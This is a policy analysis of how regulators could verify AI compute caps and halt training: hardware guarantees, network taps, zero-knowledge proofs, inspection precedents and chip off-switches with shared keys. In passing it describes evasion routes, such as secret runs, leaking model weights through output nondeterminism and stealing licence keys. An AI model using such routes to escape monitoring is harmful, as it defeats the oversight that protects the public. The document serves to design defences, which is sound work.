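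The codes don't work against a customer who rents through shell companies unless the providers check who owns each company. These ownership records are sensitive, so they should stay with the providers and have a deletion date.

### Proving a claim without handing over the records

Engineers have proposed several ways for a company to prove a statement such as "this run stayed below the cap" without revealing its records. These methods require trust in different parties, and some are closer than others to working at the scale of frontier AI.

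A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The manufacturer burns a private key into the chip. When a job starts, the chip computes a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of the software and signs the hash with that key. An auditor who has reviewed the training program compares this hash with that of the reviewed version. If they match, the program can count its own operations and report only whether the total is under the cap.

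Both sides have to trust the manufacturer, which is a lot to ask of a foreign government. They also have to trust the seal. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an early version of the technology, by exploiting information leaks and inducing faults.

These environments are also hard to use at scale. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a fairly small image model entirely inside one took about 31 times as long as normal, and that larger language models did not fit in its memory. As of April 2025, Nvidia's version for AI chips did not support jobs spread over several chips, though the company had suggested that its next generation would.

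**Hashed records with spot checks.** Jin and colleagues avoid most of this cost by training on ordinary hardware and using the sealed environment only for checks. They designed their system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further. A regulator could take the customer's place:

1. The developer's software divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps.
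2. At the edges of each block it saves the state of the computation, hashes it and sends the hash to the auditor. From then on the developer can't change that record unnoticed.
3. The auditor picks blocks at random, after receiving the hashes.
4. A sealed environment on the developer's premises loads each chosen block, checks it against its hash, re-runs the computation and reports whether the results agree.

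Recording added 11 to 36 per cent to the training time of language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It produced 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training samples. At that rate, a million samples would need 64 to 148 terabytes, and frontier runs use far more.

Someone evading a compute cap would do extra training in secret and insert the improved model into the official run. This resembles an attack that Jin and colleagues analysed, in which the operator replaces every layer of the model at a single step. Checking a random 20 per cent of blocks would catch that attack 87 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the block size. Checking one block at every step would be more reliable.

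The auditor never sees the model or the data, but the number and timing of the hashes reveal the length and pace of the run. The method also cannot detect a separate run for which the developer recorded nothing, so the regulator still needs the chip-hour total to show that too few chip-hours were left for one.

**The guarantee processor.** Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would build the auditor into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside.

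To check a cap, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computing had gone into it. The next processor would add its own share. At the end, the processors could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting point, add them up and issue one statement that the total was below the cap. An earlier report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), explains that an owner could also use receipts to show that a set of chips did no AI work in a month, if the receipts account for everything the chips did.

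Such a statement would reveal almost nothing else. But the guarantee processor has access to everything, so both sides must trust its design, its factory and whoever approves its updates. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. They also propose taking random devices apart, but testing one in every thousand would have only a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices.

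No working version exists at the required level of security. A 2024 project set out to build a demonstration unit from ordinary parts for under $5,000, without trying to meet all the security requirements. Ansari notes that the literature has not addressed how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a second processor.

**Network taps.** A survey cited by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, concluded that no single technique can adequately assure buyers that a highly capable state has not sabotaged a chip. Their design therefore doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. It puts a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world:

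1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that the operator and the verifier generate together. It also sends packets at fixed intervals, so that their timing can't carry a message.
2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is going out.
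3. The operator stores the full traffic.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator delivers the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computation and reports whether the operator declared it honestly.

If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. But the taps don't count operations, so they can't enforce a cap by themselves. They make it hard to get the product of a secret run out of the building.

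Even that leaves a gap, because re-running a language model doesn't always give exactly the same output, and an operator could hide messages in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site running 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the output exactly repeatable could close most of this gap.

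The hashes reveal little, but the operator's stored traffic includes everything that customers typed. A police agency that could never have tapped the cables might demand this archive instead. Like location records, the archive needs a deletion date and a ban on other uses. The design is also untested in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single data-centre link commonly carries 100,000.

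A **zero-knowledge proof** lets a developer prove how it ran a computation without revealing the data or the model, and it needs no trusted chip. The developer first commits to the data and model by publishing short fingerprints of them, then rewrites the computation as a long list of equations. Random challenges test whether the developer knows values that satisfy every equation, and a developer who cheated would almost certainly fail. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version that discloses only fingerprints, budgets and whether the developer kept to the agreed policy.

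Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a two-month frontier run, the proof would take the same cluster more than 160 years.

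Some proofs take less computation but establish different facts. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that a committed model reaches a stated score on an auditor's inputs. The computation needed for this proof doesn't grow with the length of training, so the proof can't show how much computing went into the model. No proof about one run can show that the developer did no others.

The most practical way to check compliance with a compute cap today is to combine an inspector's chip count, chip-hour records and spot checks that re-run some of the computing. Nobody has shown that the spot checks work at frontier scale, so a regulator should begin with the chip-hour limit and ask for re-runs only when that limit isn't enough to show that a company complied.

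### Whether the owner can refuse

FlexHEG's designers argue that the owner's consent separates their design from surveillance. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments could not unilaterally use it to spy on chips. The processor would report nothing without the owner's permission and review, and could work at a site with no outside connection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a signed certificate that owners could use as proof "if they choose to".

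In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) rejects on-chip governance for domestic use. He calls it "at the very least, a government-mandated security vulnerability" and, at worst, a backdoor that would let the government watch all computing on the chips. He cites the Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, which exploited access that US law required for police wiretaps.

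The wiretap case shows that spies will attack an access point that the law creates. It applies more closely to the chips Ball has in mind, which would examine computations for malicious use, than to a processor that only signs totals. Unlike a wiretap system, the guarantee processor would not be designed to send private content to somebody else. But all the chip's data would pass through it, and one flaw could affect every chip that carried it. Petrie and colleagues concede that the processor gives attackers another target, though they expect the enclosure and encryption to block other attacks, including theft by insiders. Nobody can say which effect is larger until someone builds and tests the device, so Ball's milder claim is plausible but unproven.

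His more serious claim depends on whether owners can refuse. In a voluntary scheme they can, though they may lose a contract or arouse suspicion. A halt system can't allow refusal, because a company that had broken the cap would be the most likely to refuse. Petrie and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that users would verify what they want to or "are asked by authorities to verify". Once the law punishes refusal, consent no longer protects anyone, so protection has to come from limits on what the authorities may ask.

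Suppose a law requires developers to prove every month that their training data contains none of the documents on a secret list. The first list holds instructions for making biological weapons. A later government adds a leaked report that embarrasses it. Even if the proof reveals nothing else about the training data, the government can use it for political control, because the harm comes from what developers are required to prove.

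Updates could remove the choice without any new law. Under the FlexHEG proposal, a chip might stop working unless its owner installs new firmware, for example every three months. The owner could read the open-source code and object, but only until the deadline. The 2024 report suggests letting every chip return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size. That would protect a small laboratory, but not a frontier developer, which needs large clusters.

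Petrie and colleagues accept that governments could use the technology for more efficient mass surveillance, but argue that a determined government could already sell chips only to licensed cloud companies and make those companies watch their customers. That is true, but a more efficient method is easier to extend, and an official who has to recruit every cloud company will meet more resistance than one who only has to change the firmware.

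Compulsory proof still has one advantage over a wiretap, because the owner knows what the government asked and can challenge it. Lawmakers can preserve this advantage by listing the permitted questions in the statute, publishing the exact code that answers each one, and banning secret demands. As with location data, adding to the list should require a vote of the legislature. If a company refuses a listed question, inspectors should visit before anyone stops its chips, but they should do so within days so that the company can't use the refusal to prolong a dangerous run. If it refuses an unlisted question, its chips should keep running while a court decides.

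## Letting inspectors in without exposing secrets

A government may refuse to trust any meter, chip or proof that a rival could have rigged. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, optimists think verification hardware that works between rival states could be in production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. Until this is settled, people will have to visit data centres. An inspector can count chips and trace cables without trusting any software, but she will also walk past trade secrets, and she may be a spy.

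### Spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

An inspection agency gives a spy legal access to guarded sites and an excuse to install electronics there. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons, was easy for spies to exploit because it borrowed experts and equipment from governments with their own interests in Iraq.

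In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed part of what American newspapers were reporting. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages between the security services, which were hiding weapons programmes from the inspectors. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* says that Washington gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intercepts that bore on disarmament and kept the rest. In Lippman and Goshko (1999), *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, officials called this intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' work. They had a point, since the units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. But the newspapers also reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. The White House denied that anyone had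 used it for regime change, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

In March, Gellman (1999) reported a more serious allegation, about a separate operation, in The Washington Post. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites by camera. At first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Gellman's unnamed officials said that the American technicians who built and maintained these relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to pick up the Iraqi army's microwave traffic, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons. The officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control, but thought discovery unlikely. They did not tell Butler or his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus.

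Washington never confirmed the hidden antennas, and Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and should have found any antennas inside. But according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002), he publicly accused the United States and other countries that year of manipulating the inspections, and said the Americans had tried to learn where Saddam Hussein was. His accusation supports the general charge but doesn't prove the relay story. The confirmed operation is enough to worry a designer, because the inspectors themselves asked for it and still couldn't control what their helper kept.

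The inspections had already ended when these newspaper reports of spying appeared. Iraq, which had long accused the inspectors of espionage, banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before the air strikes and weeks before the first reports. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Russia called for its abolition, as Springer noted in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, and the Security Council replaced it with a new body in December 1999.

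Amorim (1999) had meanwhile sent the Security Council a UN panel's proposed changes in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*. The panel wanted the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever possible and to limit its use of staff lent free by governments. It would also let intelligence services give the inspectorate information but not receive any in return. The new body adopted both rules. They wouldn't have been enough to stop the operation Gellman described, in which the spies were maintenance engineers, so the same rules have to cover anyone who installs or repairs equipment.

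James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, told Gellman that Iraq set no precedent because other countries accept arms inspections voluntarily. That distinction is fair for governments that sign an AI treaty, but a company whose government orders it to admit inspectors is closer to Iraq's position, since it can't refuse.

The inspected side can also spy on the inspectors. Former inspectors told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that Iraqi spies or informants had penetrated UN inspection operations in the 1990s. If an informant leaked the date of a surprise inspection at a data centre, the operator could evade it as easily as a scheduled audit.

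### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the most detailed rules for protecting secrets during an inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Any member state can ask it for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, whether or not that state has declared the site, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the procedure:

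1. The requesting state names the site and explains its suspicion. The OPCW chooses a team that includes no national of the requesting or the inspected state, and gives at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country.
2. The host must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival. The team then watches the exits and records what leaves.
3. The host briefs the team and points out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant.
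4. Both sides negotiate what the team may see. The host may remove papers, put covers over equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether a sample contains listed substances. It must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
5. The host may also insist on random selective access, which means that the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings and enter only those.
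6. For anything it has covered or closed, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that the object or room has no banned use. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look in from the doorway.
7. The team records only facts that bear on the suspicion and keeps no other material.

The duty to offer other proof stops a host from simply covering the evidence. Random selective access protects secrets in the rooms inspectors don't enter, but the host can't know in advance which rooms those will be.

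These rules suit chemicals better than computing. In 108 hours, a host can't easily remove every trace of a nerve agent or move a large cluster past inspectors at the gate, but it can end a training run in minutes and transfer the model over a network. Inspectors can therefore establish what equipment a site has and how it is connected, but they learn little about what the chips were running last week. They need records that the operator can no longer alter to find that out, such as hashes the regulator already holds.

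By 2021 no state had requested a challenge inspection, so the hardest part of the procedure was still untested after more than two decades. The OPCW has plenty of experience with routine visits to declared plants, but hosts have much less reason to resist those.

### Classified handling and liability for leaks

Inspectors leave with information in their notes and their memories. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organisation to ask for the minimum it needs and to give staff access only to what their jobs require. Where possible, the organisation's files must not identify the plant they describe. The most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked at the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and they may not pass what they learn to any government, including their own.

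A state can mark information as confidential, and the OPCW grades it on three levels of sensitivity. Under the OPCW's revised policy (2017), no state may use this marking to conceal a violation. When deciding what is confidential, the organisation's head must consider whether disclosure would give a commercial firm a selective advantage, which is the concern AI companies would raise.

The head of the OPCW must investigate a leak if a state alleges a breach, or if there is enough evidence without a complaint. The head disciplines the offender and in serious cases can waive the person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organisation. But under the annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a secret worth billions could at best sue an employee with an ordinary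 salary.

Nobody asked the commission to settle a dispute in its first 19 years, the OPCW (2016) reported. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) described its members still practising on a mock case. This may mean that the rules work, but it may also mean that victims don't notice leaks or can't trace them, or that their governments prefer not to complain. The designers of an AI treaty therefore shouldn't treat the record as proof that the rules work.

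### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

Good confidentiality rules don't guarantee that a country will accept inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He also objected that it would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons.

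The United States had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention four years earlier, and the draft protocol repeated that treaty's promise of confidentiality almost word for word. One difference is that chemical tests can be limited to a list of banned substances, whereas a swab at a biotechnology company could pick up a microbe that may itself be the company's secret. Model weights pose the same problem, because an inspector who left with a copy would have the product.

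Britain ran practice inspections at pharmaceutical plants in the 1990s and maintained that managed access could protect commercial secrets. Such exercises show that plant managers and inspectors can agree on what to cover. They are weaker evidence that managed access prevents theft, because inspectors in a friendly exercise have no reason to steal.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

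Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of the problem. They may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead before a country dismantles it, but they must not learn how it is built. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object's radiation inside a closed box and shows only a green or a red light. The light might turn green if the object contains more than an agreed amount of plutonium. The owner has to trust that the box stores and transmits nothing else, and the inspector that the owner hasn't rigged the light.

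*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method in which the secret measurement never appears. Both sides first agree on a reference warhead, such as one the inspector picks from a deployed missile. The owner then sends neutrons through the reference warhead and through the object being tested, and detectors count the neutrons that come out.

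Suppose 300 neutrons would pass through the reference warhead and reach one detector. The owner secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, so that it will end at 1,000, and preloads the others to reach the same total. A genuine warhead then gives about 1,000 counts at every detector, which reveals nothing about its shape. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through to the first detector gives 1,100 there.

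The owner could cheat by loading 600 counts into the detectors meant for the fake. But the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. A set adjusted for the fake has a 50 per cent chance of going behind the reference warhead, where it would give the wrong total. After ten rounds, the owner's chance of escaping detection is below one in 1,000.

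The inventors tested the idea in computer simulations, and a team that included Glaser and Goldston later used it in a laboratory to tell apart arrangements of metal cubes. The method can't be copied directly for AI because it relies on warheads of one type being nearly identical. No two training runs are alike, so there is no reference run to compare with. Data centre inspections could still use parts of the method by agreeing on a narrow question in advance, letting the inspector make the random choices, and reporting only whether the site passed.

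### Inspecting a data centre

The cluster of 20,000 chips described earlier can't exceed the compute cap within a quarter as long as its operator keeps the 7,200 chips that serve customers off the training network. If those 7,200 chips fill 100 racks, inspectors could pick 20 racks at random, count the chips in them and trace the cables. If the operator had secretly connected 20 of the 100 racks to the training network, which would let the run exceed the cap by up to 11 per cent, the inspectors would have a better than 99 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. If it had connected only two, they would have a 36 per cent chance, but two racks would take the run less than 1 per cent over the cap. Random access therefore suits a compute cap, because the violations it tends to miss are small. The inspectors would also seal the unused network ports and return without notice, since an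 operator could reconnect the racks the next day.

| Part of the site | What inspectors need | What the operator may cover | What they learn anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The number of racks, and a chip count in the racks they choose | The inside of all other racks | The site's capacity |
| Cables | Whether the serving racks connect to the training network | Switch settings and wiring within the training cluster | The rough size of each cluster |
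| Power supply | One reading for the whole site, to help find hidden chips | Readings over time | How busy the site is that day |
| Building and cooling | A look into every room that could hold chips | Pumps, pipes and control panels | The floor plan |
| Screens, code and model weights | Nothing | Everything | Nothing, if staff log off and inspectors carry no cameras |

If the halt order bans a training method, a visit isn't enough to verify compliance. Automated checks would have to do that while keeping the code private.

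An international inspectorate should employ its inspectors directly and exclude nationals of the accusing and inspected states from each inspection. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the convention's member states also receive each proposed inspector's name and nationality and say in writing whether they accept that person. States should accept or reject inspectors when they draw up a standing list, because objections during an emergency would delay the inspection.

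The specialists who could best spot a disguised cluster have mostly worked for a few leading companies and may want to go back. The inspectorate could pay them not to join an AI company for two years after they leave. It can hire ordinary data-centre technicians to count chips and trace cables, since they are less likely to understand the secrets they see. Before anyone installs a meter, the operator should be allowed to open it, or to take apart another it picks at random from the same batch.

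When a company reports a leak, the inspectorate should suspend the suspected inspector's access but continue its inspections with other staff. Otherwise a company could escape an inspection by inventing a leak. An outside investigator should handle the case, since the head of the inspectorate has an interest in clearing the organization. The investigator will need a log of who entered which room and read which document. Member states should also pay into a compensation fund, which the chemical convention lacks. It will often be impossible to prove where a secret escaped, so the fund could pay part of the loss when the log shows that an inspector had access and the company can show that its own security was sound. No fund could compensate for the theft of a frontier model's weights, so inspectors should never have access to them.

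### When nobody trusts the monitoring

Managed access still requires both sides to believe that a partial view is enough. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that states might demand full visibility of every workload if someone finds a way to fool the monitoring, or if governments merely suspect that a rival has. As a last resort, they might switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it.

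Of these fallbacks, full visibility would expose the training methods and customer data that managed access is meant to protect, while a chip without power reveals almost nothing beyond its existence and location. Even a hostile inspector can safely be allowed near a chip that is switched off. But the owner loses business because the chips can't serve customers. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, switching off 100,000 of them costs $4.8 million a day.

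This suggests a different rule on nationality for chips that are switched off, where inspectors could come from the rival state. That state is most likely to believe its own inspectors, and they would have little to steal. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders are unlikely to agree to anything similar for AI today, but might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. Military data centres would be the hardest case. Satellite images, power-supply data and chip purchase records could partly replace visits there, but would leave more doubt.

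The fallback also creates an opportunity for abuse. A country that is behind in AI loses less when everyone switches off, so it has a reason to claim it no longer trusts the monitoring. Voting rules can block some bad-faith demands, but the treaty should also define what counts as a monitoring failure, such as a broken seal or a chip count that doesn't match the records. A country that suspects a failure but lacks such evidence could demand an immediate inspection, and the chips would keep running unless the inspectors found a failure.

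## Building the off switch and dividing its keys

Inspectors can switch chips off by hand only in buildings they can find and enter, but a switch inside the chip could also stop hardware that its owner has hidden. Engineers can build this switch in two ways. With a stop command, a chip runs until it receives a signed order to stop. With an operating licence, it runs only while somebody keeps renewing a signed permission. An attacker who blocks messages can therefore keep chips running under the first design but shut them down under the second, while one who steals a signing key can do the reverse.

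### Stop commands and operating licences

A stop command has to reach the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rules the method out because nobody can reliably signal a chip in an unknown place that its owner has shielded and kept off the internet. James Petrie, who also helped to design the guarantee processor, prefers a dead man's switch, which works like the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down:

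1. Engineers scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each performs a simple task that the chip can't do without, such as routing data.
2. Each block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs the number with a private key and returns the result as a licence, which works only once.
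4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory wired into the circuit, and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero the block stops working, and so does the part of the chip that depends on it.

Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an H100. An attacker usually needs only one weak point, but bypassing this off switch would mean disabling most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The main version stores no secret on the chip, so taking the chip apart would not reveal a key.

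Petrie reports no prototype, and he warns that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work. He earlier proposed a firmware version that relies on security hardware already in chips. It would be ready sooner than a new chip design, but it might give a skilled attacker a single point to break.

| What goes wrong | Stop command | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone blocks the messages | Chips keep running: failed stop | Chips stop when their allowance runs out: wrongful stop |
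| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can stop chips: wrongful stop | The thief can keep chips running through a halt: failed stop |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can stop the chips | Nobody can restart them |
| Someone forces the issuer to stop chips | The issuer sends the command: wrongful stop | The issuer withholds licences: wrongful stop |
| Someone forces the issuer to spare them | The issuer sends nothing: failed stop | The issuer keeps signing: failed stop |

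Neither design protects against an issuer who gives in to pressure, but withholding licences is easier to disguise than sending a wrongful stop command. A stop command leaves a signed order that a court can examine, while an issuer who withholds licences can blame a broken server. The law should therefore treat an unexplained licence lapse as a stop order and make the issuer publish a signed reason within hours.

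Someone who steals the key used to sign licences could issue working licences for as long as the chips last, because nobody can change the public key in the circuit. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips, which would limit the damage to one batch. But if a whole batch goes to one buyer, whoever holds its key can cut off that buyer alone. Mixing batches across buyers would prevent this, though an issuer who sees where each request comes from can still refuse licences to a single company.

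The length of a licence involves a trade-off between the two kinds of error. Petrie suggests a period of days, so that engineers have time to repair a broken connection or deliver licences by satellite or on a storage device. But during a lawful halt, the developer could keep computing with whatever allowance it had left. If the cluster of 20,000 chips described earlier had just received three days' allowance, it could still do 1.44 million chip-hours of work, about 5 per cent of what the compute cap would permit. Waiting wouldn't use up the allowance, because the blocks count operations, not hours.

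The allowance also starts at zero whenever a chip powers on. This helps against theft, because a thief has to unplug chips to move them, but it's dangerous for a data centre that loses electricity while its outside connection is down. Nobody can prepare spare licences in advance, because the random numbers they depend on don't exist yet.

Licences are the only method that can reach hidden chips, but also the only one that can shut down a hospital's cloud service because a cut cable stopped new licences from arriving. A designer could build the blocks into every chip but grant a month's allowance to sites that accept inspections and a few days' allowance to the rest. Officials would know the addresses of inspected sites, so they could cut the power to any that ignored a halt.

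### How many people should have to sign

Under a k-of-n rule, no single issuer can decide alone. In the simplest version, the chip checks several signatures, one from each holder. Cryptographers can also split a single key. For a 2-of-n rule, the key is the point where a secret line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets another point on that line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key because any number of lines could pass through it. A 3-of-n rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

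With suitable methods, the holders can produce a signature from their shares without assembling the key in one place, where somebody could steal it. They can also issue new shares when a holder leaves, without changing the public key in the chips. The old shares remain dangerous until their owners delete them, because enough of them together can still produce a valid signature.

Petrie recommends such a quorum to guard against theft, but leaves open who should belong to it. He mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities.

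Suppose five independent holders share the key for a stop command. Each has a 5 per cent chance of giving in when someone tries to force a wrongful stop, and a 20 per cent chance of refusing a justified one. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either chance.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, a wrongful stop happens if at least three holders give in. There are ten ways to pick three holders out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five:

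10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

A justified stop fails if at least three refuse:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

The same method gives the other rows of this table. The last column shows the licence rule with the same odds.

| Signatures needed to stop | Wrongful stop | Failed stop | Signatures needed to renew a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.03% | 5 of 5 |
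| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 4 of 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 6% | 3 of 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 26% | 2 of 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 67% | 1 of 5 |

The best row depends on how much worse a failed stop is than a wrongful one. Suppose that for every real emergency, officials or intruders attempt ten wrongful stops. Moving from three signatures to two then reduces expected harm only if a failed stop is more than about four times as harmful as a wrongful one. Moving from two to one does so only if a failed stop is more than about 320 times as harmful. By this arithmetic, someone who expects a runaway AI system to kill everybody would accept even a single signature, while someone who sees the switch mainly as a political weapon would want at least three. The arithmetic leaves out one drawback of the single signature. It would produce two wrongful stops for every emergency, and governments would probably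 scrap such a system.

A two-stage system would make the choice less stark. Any two holders could order a 72-hour pause, and a longer stop would need three. With the same numbers, the first stage would fail in only 0.7 per cent of emergencies, and about one wrongful pause in twenty would last longer than 72 hours. In a real emergency, a holder who had refused would have three days to look at the evidence.

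Under licence renewal, holders sign to keep the chips running, so they can stop them by not signing. If m of the five must sign a renewal, any 6 − m of them can stop the chips. A designer who requires all five signatures for safety therefore lets any one holder stop everything, as in the top row of the table, with its 23 per cent chance of a wrongful stop. A 3-of-5 rule is the only one that requires the same number of holders to stop the chips in both designs.

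Renewals also create many more chances for an accidental stop. Suppose each of five holders has a 0.1 per cent chance of missing any given day's renewal through illness or a broken connection, and the chips have no spare allowance. If all five must sign, the chance of at least one accidental stop in a year is 84 per cent. If any three are enough, the chance is about one in 270,000.

People can't approve each licence personally either. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to about 23,000 licences a second. Even if engineers could cover many blocks with one signature, the holders' computers would have to sign automatically, and a holder would vote for a stop by switching a computer off. The licence keys must therefore stay in machines that answer requests around the clock, while the key for a stop command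 can stay in a safe until someone needs it.

### When five holders act as one

These figures assume that each holder decides independently. If three of the five are agencies of one government, or allies that always follow the same leader, whoever controls that government or leader has three signatures. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the chance of a wrongful stop then rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent and the chance of a failed stop from 6 to 20 per cent, the same as with a single key holder. Even if only two holders always act together, the chances rise to 0.7 and 10 per cent.

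Holders who aren't allies can still face the same pressure. If a powerful state threatens all five at once in one attempt out of ten, and each then has a 50 per cent chance of giving in, the overall chance of a wrongful stop becomes about 5 per cent. It would be 0.7 per cent if the holders were pressured separately, with the same average chance of giving in.

Pressure on key holders can also come from a court, which can order every holder in its country to sign. Holders may keep their keys in hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that Petrie recommends. If they all buy from one manufacturer, a single flaw could expose every key.

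With a 3-of-5 rule, no more than two holders should answer to the same government or court system, depend on the same funder, or use the same supplier's equipment. Three holders who shared such a tie could order a stop or block one by themselves. This limit is hard to meet in a domestic system, where all holders are subject to the same courts and most probably depend on the same budget. Independent judges or a university could hold some keys, but they would need round-the-clock technical staff and protection. An international system has more candidates, though countries will bargain over votes as well as independence.

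### The record of other built-in access

Opponents of off switches often cite earlier cases in which governments had access built into communications equipment. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says the Clipper Chip "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors".

Each Clipper chip had its own key, which the US government split in two. Two federal agencies, the Treasury Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, were each to hold one half, and police with legal authority to wiretap would collect both. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could feed the access mechanism false data, keep the encryption and lock the government out. CyberScoop's account wrongly says the flaw gave outsiders the government's access. Because the flaw let people escape surveillance, the comparable risk for an off switch is that it fails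 to stop the AI.

The comparison with Clipper is weaker on secrecy, because the government classified Clipper's encryption method, whereas outsiders could review the design of an off switch before any factory made it. Few people bought the Clipper chip, so nobody found out whether the two government agencies that held its keys would have resisted pressure from their own government. NVIDIA also blames Clipper for undermining users' confidence. A loss of confidence would matter for AI chips too, but Clipper's customers could easily buy something else, while buyers of frontier AI chips have few alternatives.

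In Greece, intruders used wiretapping functions that the phone company had never put into service. Ericsson had supplied Vodafone Greece's exchanges with lawful interception software, but Vodafone hadn't bought the part that would have let its staff operate and log the taps. In 2004, someone installed hidden software that ran the wiretapping functions directly. It copied the calls of about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, until Ericsson's engineers found it in March 2005 (Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, IEEE Spectrum, 2007).

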